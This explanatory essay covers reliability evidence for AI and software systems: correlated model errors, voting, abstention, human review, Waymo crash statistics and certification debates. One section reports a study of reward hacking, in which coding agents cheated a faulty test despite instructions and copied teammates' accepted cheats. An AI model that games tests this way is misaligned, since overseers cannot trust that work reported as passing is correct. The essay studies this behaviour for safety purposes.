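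For less demanding claims, testers can avoid the question by treating the models and the vote as one system. Testing a claim of four nines still takes the usual 30,000 failure-free trials, though voting may make the system more likely to pass.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on the output. Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of whether such versions fail independently in the 1980s and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly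 tested reference program.

The versions were individually reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input. Of the 27 versions, 23 had more than three nines, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of them. If the failures were independent, the individual failure rates would predict only about 126 joint failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

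Voting would still have helped. The published counts of joint failures imply that at least two versions in an average group of three would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, whereas an average single version failed on 702. Voting would therefore have added about 1.3 nines, compared with 2.8 if the failures had been independent.

About half of the faults affected two or more versions, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. In another shared fault, the test for whether three points lie on a straight line left out one possible arrangement. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

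Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the main result.

### Hard inputs

Programmers who never communicate still work on the same problem, and some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

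P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on half of those and no others, so its failure probability is 0.5 percent. A majority of three also fails on half of the hard inputs, so voting leaves the failure probability at 0.5 percent, while the formula for independent failures gives 0.0075 percent. If each version failed on more than half of the hard inputs, voting would make the system worse.

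AI can now write the versions cheaply, so researchers have repeated the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

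The average program failed on 387 inputs and the average group of three failed on 131, so voting added about half a nine. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 68 percent had no failures, but the average was still 131 because many programs failed on some of the same inputs. The figures imply that at least 18 of the 48 programs failed together on some input. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the common faults in their experiment came from ambiguity.

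Voting helps more when the programs come from different models, but still less than it would if they failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of that gain.

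### Shared errors between language models

Models also share errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

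Correlated errors matter for companies that use a panel of models as the grader. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The design-effect formula for test items built from a single template also gives the number of independent votes a panel is worth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8 percent. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors are differences of opinion.

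Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, must fail when every model is wrong. All 67 models in the study were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2 percent, so no such rule could score above 94.8 percent, about 1.3 nines. The best single model scored 83.6 percent. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 17, since other benchmarks have turned out to contain many such errors.

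Multiple-choice questions can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. Chen found that at least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, probably because, with so many models, some guess correctly. When the models had to write out their answers to 79 of these questions, every model was wrong on 10 of them.

Voting can also do worse than using the best model alone. Chen tested majority voting with every group of three from 15 models. On the harder of two tests, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the group's best member on average, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, a group of different models beat repeated answers from a single model by about 2.7 points.

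A second model can also act as a checker, with people looking only at cases where the two disagree. The errors that get through are those on which both models agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In tests of 15 open models, using one way of reading the models' internal judgments, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. Both models then accepted 8.9 percent of false claims instead of 9.8 percent. With another way of reading them, the share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

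The correlation would matter far more for more reliable models. If both models have the same small error rate p, the first term becomes negligible and the result is close to ρp. With ρ at 0.26, a checker leaves about a quarter of the errors uncaught and adds 0.6 of a nine, whether the first model has two nines or five. This assumes that the correlation stays the same as errors become rare, which these tests cannot show.

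### The voter as a single point of failure

The rule that combines the answers can itself fail. If it fails with probability v, and the models would defeat a perfect vote with probability Φ, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)Φ

The system's failure rate can never be lower than the voter's failure rate, v, so a system with four nines needs a voter with at least four nines. A short program that compares numbers may be that reliable, but a language model that judges whether two long answers mean the same thing may not be.

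In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to a system that reads images of web pages and returns the official hazard statements for a chemical. They gave three models the pages for nine substances, ten times each. The vote kept every hazard statement that a majority of the models reported. The failure probabilities are ranges because they depend on the assessor's prior beliefs. They are also based on the assumption that 80 percent of real requests are for substances with several hazard statements.

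| System | Failures | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05 to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2 to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9 to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2 to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but the best model, GPT-5 mini, made no mistakes. All seven of Gemini's failures were on the same substance, so the runs provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. We cannot tell from these results whether the vote or GPT-5 mini is more reliable. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter failing on 5 percent of demands would largely erase the vote's advantage over Gemini.

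The one failed vote began with a server error, which the formula does not cover. The error removed Gemini's answer, so the other two models had to agree on every statement, and Qwen left one out. Such fallbacks need testing too, because a system that depends on three models' services will fall back more often than a system that depends on one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents can see each other's work, their failures may no longer be independent, even if they were when each agent was tested alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct programs failed that test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

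In the main experiments, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated when the record included a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 4 percent when it included only honest work. A vote among such agents would give little protection. Suppose three agents cheat at these rates. If they work separately, two or more will cheat on about 1.4 percent of problems. If they work in turn, each sees the earlier work, and the system accepts every cheat, two or more will cheat on about 10.5 percent. That is worse than the 7 percent for one agent alone, because a cheat by either of the first two agents usually leads to another.

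An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other work. The obvious precaution for a voting system is to hide each agent's answer from the others until all have voted.

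### A million steps without an error

The strongest case for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99.9 percent of moves right would make about a thousand mistakes.

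Their system, MAKER, used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. MAKER kept collecting answers until one led all the others by k votes. If a right answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

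1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

When errors are rare, requiring the winning answer to lead by k votes multiplies the number of nines by about k. A model with three nines per step would reach nine nines with a lead of three votes.

| Success per step without voting | Lead needed for at least a 95% chance of solving the puzzle | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 votes | 97.6% |
| 99% | 4 votes | 98.9% |
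| 99.9% | 3 votes | 99.9% |

MAKER used a lead of three votes and solved the puzzle without an error. The lead needed for this reliability rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need only slightly more voting at each step.

Several features of the task made this possible. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each step was tiny and needed little information, and errors did not become noticeably more common as the puzzle grew. Every move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could compare votes exactly.

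Most importantly, the model's errors were mostly random. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which removed many of the cases where the first two votes on a step were both wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

Most work people give to agents lacks some of these features. If a model misreads a refund policy, it will probably misread it in every vote. Kim and colleagues found that the errors left after voting tend to recur on the same inputs. Meyerson and colleagues mostly leave to future work the problem of devising a strategy and dividing an open-ended task into steps. They also acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, which they chose as a test of long, exact execution.

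The result also doesn't prove the reliability that the formula predicts. A million correct steps, if they count as independent trials, support a failure probability of at most about 3 in a million per step, or 5.5 nines. The formula's nine nines still depend on the assumption that votes err independently. The 10,000-step comparison could not establish this independence, because it is compatible with two wrong votes on as many as 3 steps in 10,000, or about 300 steps in the full puzzle.

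### Answering only when confident

A system can also abstain, answering only when it is confident and passing other cases to people. Its coverage is the share of demands it answers itself. Suppose a model with two nines gets 100 of 10,000 demands wrong, and the company sends the 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence scores to human reviewers. The error rate on the other 9,000 depends on how many of the 100 errors are among the 1,000 answers sent to reviewers.

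| Share of errors sent to reviewers | Errors left in 9,000 answers | Error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.56% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.11% | 3.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.011% | 4.0 |

If the score were unrelated to correctness, the 10 percent of answers sent to reviewers would contain 10 percent of the errors, so coverage would fall and reliability would stay the same. To gain two nines at 90 percent coverage, the score has to flag about 99 percent of the errors. Confident mistakes go unflagged, so they limit abstention just as shared failures limit voting.

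Chen measured this with a cheap model that passed its least confident questions to a stronger one. The confidence score was based on how closely five answers agreed, and it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90 percent of the time. For the same budget, using the score to choose which questions to pass on was 12 percentage points more accurate than choosing them at random. When Chen added noise until the score was little better than chance, the advantage fell to about 1 point.

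Agreement within a panel is also a kind of confidence score. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. A system that answered only those items would cut its error rate from 28 to 9 percent, a gain of half a nine, but would leave more than two-thirds of the items to people. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of the items they agreed on unanimously.

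An error detector that works well in testing can be less accurate once it is in use. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. On familiar data, it ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On datasets it had not seen, this fell to between 64 and 66 percent.

Accuracy alone also does not show how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76 percent reliability target, people had to review 39.2 percent of cases for one system and 29.6 percent for the other. At a million demands a day, reviewing even 10 percent for five minutes each would take about 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

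### How well people catch rare errors

Passing a case to a person adds reliability only if that person gets it right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers planted.

Suppose the confidence score in the earlier example sends 90 of the 100 errors to reviewers. If reviewers catch a third of them, 60 get through, along with the 10 that were never sent for review, which leaves 70 errors in 10,000 demands, or 2.2 nines. If reviewers caught nine in ten, the total would be 19 errors, or 2.7 nines. Both figures assume that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one.

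People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect. For example, people looking for abnormal blood cells answer "no" more often when few samples contain any. A second reviewer may not fix this, because people who see the same low rate of problems tend to miss the same cases.

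*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research finding that long periods of monitoring make people worse at detecting errors. People also check an automated system less as it becomes more reliable. Abstention has an advantage over asking people to check everything, because reviewers see errors often enough to expect them. In the example, 9 percent of the cases sent to reviewers contain errors, compared with 1 percent of all cases. This advantage shrinks as the model improves.

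Checking less can also be reasonable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) considers a financial brief with nine figures, where each figure takes three minutes to check and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, so it saves time overall only if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contain an error. If one brief in 1,000 does, reviewers would spend 450 hours to prevent a single ten-hour loss. At that error rate, full checking makes sense only if a missed error would waste more than 450 hours.

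## What driverless cars show about proving reliability in operation

Driverless taxis now cover millions of miles a week, so they are a good test of how well a record in real use can support a claim of very high reliability. Reliability is hardest to prove for deaths, because human drivers already cause so few per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died in almost 3 trillion miles of driving in the United States, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, which is about eight nines of reliability per mile.

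### RAND's calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as one trial in a zero-failure test. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

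Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer if the improvement is modest. Suppose H is the human rate and the cars' rate is lower by a share A. For 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance that the cars pass, RAND's formula amounts to

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − A) / (A² × H)

A 20 percent improvement in the death rate takes 11 billion miles to show, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. A 5 percent improvement takes 215 billion miles. Improvements in injury and crash rates take far fewer miles to show because injuries and crashes are more common than deaths.

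| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show the rate is no worse, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The formula is inaccurate for large improvements because it approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which works badly when there are only a few. For a car with 80 percent fewer deaths, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than a car with no deaths would need. By the exact method, such a car would have an 87 percent chance of passing a test of 578 million miles that allows two deaths. Proving a large improvement therefore takes hundreds of millions of miles rather than billions.

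Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves in six years.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Google's project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same parts of Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

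Waymo's benchmark for human drivers starts from police crash records and estimates of total passenger-vehicle mileage, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary widely between districts, so Waymo gives more weight to those where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Both sides of the comparison count every vehicle in a crash, regardless of fault. About 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

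| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. All three reductions are much too large to be due to chance. The reduction in serious crashes is the least precise, since Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent of the human rate. Measured in nines per mile, Waymo's reliability is 6.2 for avoiding injury crashes, compared with 5.4 for human drivers, and 8.0 for avoiding serious crashes, compared with 6.7.

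Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the upper limit on its death rate at 95 percent confidence would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark of 1.09. With one death, the limit would be 1.75. RAND's figure is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

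The wait for enough miles is shorter than RAND's figures suggest. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 578 million around the end of 2027, enough to show a large reduction in deaths if there is one. A 20 percent reduction would still take more than 50 years to show. RAND was right that this many miles were out of reach before release, since Waymo collected most of its miles while carrying passengers.

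### Independent assessments and criticism

Waymo chose its own method of comparison, though it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and lists individual crashes so that others can check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made a separate comparison. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places and period, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

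Auto Service World gives the injury rates behind the second figure as 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. That implies only about 14 injury crashes, so the true reduction could be from about 68 to 90 percent. Waymo's analysis puts both rates more than twice as high, partly because it counts any alleged injury and corrects for unreported crashes, but the two analyses found similar reductions. Their results for individual cities differ more. IIHS found that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

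Waymo's comparison corrects for unreported injuries using a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, but their age explains little of the reduction. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than recent human-driven models.

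Other problems with the comparison are harder to settle. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive drivers cover, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. It also cannot adjust for the time of day. A car with no passengers has fewer people in it to injure, although this doesn't affect the rate of airbag deployments, which shows the same 82 percent reduction.

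*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports two further problems raised by Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. Remote staff help the cars in difficult situations, so the safety record reflects both the cars and the staff, and it might not last if each employee had to look after many more cars. The software also keeps changing, so much of the mileage comes from versions no longer on the road. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. That is true, but it means the figures average many versions rather than measure the current one.

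Reimer also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. The reduction in injury crashes is three-quarters of one order of magnitude.

### Whether minor crashes predict deaths

Reliability can be shown sooner for frequent events than for rare ones, because the number of miles required is inversely proportional to the event's rate. The table gives the time a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter would need to show that it is no worse than human drivers, if it had no failures of the kind in question.

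| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 377 | 0.8 million | 1.5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 161 | 1.9 million | 3.4 days |
| Serious injury or death | 21 | 14 million | 26 days |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 16.5 months |

A developer who updates the software every few weeks can therefore compare each version's injury rate with that of human drivers, but not its death rate. It would help to know whether fewer injuries imply fewer deaths.

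There are good reasons to expect some connection between the rates of minor and fatal crashes. Many fatal crashes begin with the same mistakes as minor ones, and Waymo's cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted. Waymo's reduction is also largest for serious injuries, so its advantage shows no sign of shrinking as crashes get worse.

However, the reduction depends strongly on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The overall reduction would therefore be different on roads with a different mix of crashes, even if the cars drove equally well. Leaving out crashes at junctions and those with pedestrians and cyclists, all of which are rare on freeways, lowers the reduction in injury crashes from 82 to 67 percent.

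A machine may also fail in ways that people don't. Suppose a fault caused one fatal crash per 100 million miles and no minor ones. That fault alone would kill people at about the same rate as human drivers do from all causes. But it would add only about three crashes to Waymo's 183, too few to detect in the injury figures, because such a count typically varies by about 13 by chance. The fault could be detected in the count of serious crashes, which includes deaths and is so low that three more would double it.

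### The freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. Regulators restricted the service in May 2026 after incidents similar to those that later led Waymo to pause freeway rides nationwide. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving, according to a letter from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). Waymo gradually brought the rides back from late July.

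The problem returned when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. Sataua reports that the department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and another that had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere for the second time that year.

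Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. They therefore add nothing to its crash figures, which it compares with human driving on surface streets, not freeways. The department still called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars entered lanes where people were working, a danger that would not have raised the crash rate until someone was hit.

Measuring reliability per mile also hides the problem. At 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles during those 40 days, so 11 incidents is one per 2 million miles, or 6.3 nines. But a car can enter a closed lane only when it meets one. If the fleet met 1,100 closed lanes in that time, its reliability was two nines per closure. Construction crews care about reliability per closure, which a regulator can't calculate without knowing how many closures the fleet met.

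### One fault in thousands of cars

After the suspension, Waymo issued two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 cars in its fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes and had no permanent remedy at the end of November, so Waymo was keeping the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer.

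Waymo's 4,488 cars run the same software, so if one misreads a lane closure, the next car to arrive will probably misread it too. Human drivers mostly make such mistakes independently. The miles that Waymo's cars drive under the same unusual conditions are therefore not independent trials.

Mileage is especially poor evidence about events that affect many cars at once. Suppose a citywide emergency occurs once every five years on average and gives each of 1,000 cars a 1 percent chance of a serious crash. That would cause ten serious crashes in a day. Over five years at 200 million miles a year, those crashes would add one per 100 million miles, roughly doubling Waymo's present rate of serious crashes. Yet two years of driving would have a 67 percent chance of including no such emergency.

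Shared software does make repairs faster. Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Human drivers could not all be retrained that quickly. But a repair that reaches every car may still not work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received new software. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether that update had failed, because most of the violations under investigation had happened after it.

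### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation uses only miles driven as evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as saying that RAND's conclusion is right for anyone who has only that evidence, provided that the car and its use stay the same. Developers also have evidence from design reviews, simulation and track tests. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues worked out how to give this additional evidence some weight without trusting it too much.

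In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is no higher than some very low level ε. Many priors fit this belief. The worst of them, if the car then drives without a death, puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above the human rate H, because a car only slightly worse than people is the hardest kind of bad car to detect. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is no worse than people is therefore at least

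θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Hn))

If an assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, 69 million miles without a death are enough to make the assessor 95 percent confident that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. That is a quarter of RAND's mileage figure.

A death makes the calculation much less favourable, and it requires the assessor to also state the lowest death rate they find believable. If the rate could be zero, the worst prior would put the whole 90 percent at zero, and a single death would leave the assessor with no confidence. The table uses a thousandth of the human rate as the lowest believable rate.

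| Initial confidence that the rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate | Miles for 95% confidence, no deaths | Miles for 95% confidence, one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1,107 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 905 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 703 million |
| RAND's approach, no prior belief | 275 million | 435 million |

If there are no deaths, a 50 percent prior requires about as many miles as RAND's approach, and only a strong prior reduces that number much. After one death, even the strong prior requires more miles than RAND's approach, because in the worst case a good car would be extraordinarily safe, and the death is therefore much more likely to have come from a bad one.

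For a fleet with Waymo's mileage and a prior of 90 percent, the assessor's minimum confidence would be 99.4 percent after no deaths but 15 percent after one. The 15 percent figure assumes that the lowest believable death rate is a thousandth of the human rate. If it were a hundredth, the figure would be 63 percent. The result after a death therefore depends heavily on a number that hardly anyone could justify. The method is more useful for planning tests, or for showing how much a claim relies on prior belief, than for judging a fleet that has had a fatal crash.

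The 90 percent figure also needs support. The closed-lane and school-bus faults both seem to have persisted after an attempted fix, which is a reason to be careful about how much to trust a developer's engineering before there is evidence from the road.

### Simulated road tests

Simulation can supply some of that prior evidence, and it can create dangerous situations much more often than real traffic does. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the other cars in a simulation to make dangerous manoeuvres when they were most likely to cause a crash. The training left out the long, uneventful stretches of driving. As in importance sampling, they then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. They tested a real automated car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and found that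 the method evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

A speed-up of that size would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the weighting gives the right answer only if the simulation has the right frequencies. If real drivers cut in front of the car twice as often as simulated ones do, the estimated rate of crashes from cutting in will be half the true rate, no matter how many miles the computer simulates. The method also varies only what other vehicles do, so it won't produce an unusual lane closure unless someone adds one to the simulation.

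Waymo has used simulation because driverless cars have had few fatal crashes to study. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is direct evidence, which road mileage cannot yet provide, that the software would not repeat many fatal human mistakes. But the set includes only crashes that human drivers had, so the simulations cannot reveal a fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

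Developers can check a simulator against real crash records for types of crash that have happened often enough. If it predicts about 88 injury crashes from rear-end collisions and 15 at junctions over Waymo's 271 million miles, it matches the record for those types. The record includes only three serious-injury crashes, which is too few for this kind of check.

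## What proof, system design and staged release can add to testing

Some reliability claims are too strong for any practical amount of testing or driving to support. Engineers have argued for more than 30 years about whether such claims should still be expressed as numbers. They have also found ways to rely less on testing, by proving part of a system correct, limiting what the rest can do, or releasing the system in small steps.

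### The dispute over numerical targets

Some engineers think it is wrong to assign software a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the usual calculation treats each run of a program like the toss of a coin, with the same chance of failure every time. Most programs store information that affects later runs. Suppose a program adds one to a counter whenever it runs, and gives a wrong output when the counter goes past 65,535 and returns to zero. It would pass 65,535 trials in a row, more than twice the number needed for four nines, and then fail on the next one. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020.

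Daniels and Tudor also point out that running a million copies for an hour each is no evidence that any copy will run for two hours. This matters for AI agents, which developers can test in thousands of parallel copies. A fault that appears only after weeks of accumulated memory would not show up in any short run.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on the development process, as civil aviation does. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets objectives for how developers specify, check and document a program, but engineers are not allowed to infer a failure rate from meeting them. Daniels and Tudor cite the safety record in the standard's favour. When they wrote, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and no passenger jet had been lost because software developed to this standard or its predecessor failed to meet its requirements.

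Littlewood and Strigini had objected in 1993 that aviation required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They regard a good process as fairly weak evidence. If a development method has met its target in all n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed again is

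(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 successes in 20 projects, the formula gives 95 percent. It also assumes that the earlier products are known to have met the target and that the new project resembles the earlier ones.

The jets' record is itself statistical evidence. If they have flown a billion hours with such software and had no accidents, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 3 accidents per billion hours for all the software on board. But Daniels and Tudor leave out accidents in which the software met unsafe requirements, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Counting the four such accidents they describe would raise the limit to about 9 per billion hours. Either figure would be impressive, but it is an average over many different products, and nobody could have known it when certifying any one of them.

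In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the dispute over assigning probabilities to design faults. They reported that engineers who reject these probabilities see the demand for them as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Others had begun citing Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to defend the existing rules, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, regulators were right to certify aircraft without such evidence.

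Littlewood and Strigini reply that neither group can defend its preferred practices without arguing that they lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. The counter and leap-day examples show that the assumptions behind a test can be false, and Littlewood and Strigini would put a probability on that too. If the analysis ends in low confidence that a system meets its target, they call this "a benefit, not a defect". They also point out that the risk assessment of a whole plant or aircraft relies on the computer's figure, so nobody can support the assessment without supporting that figure.

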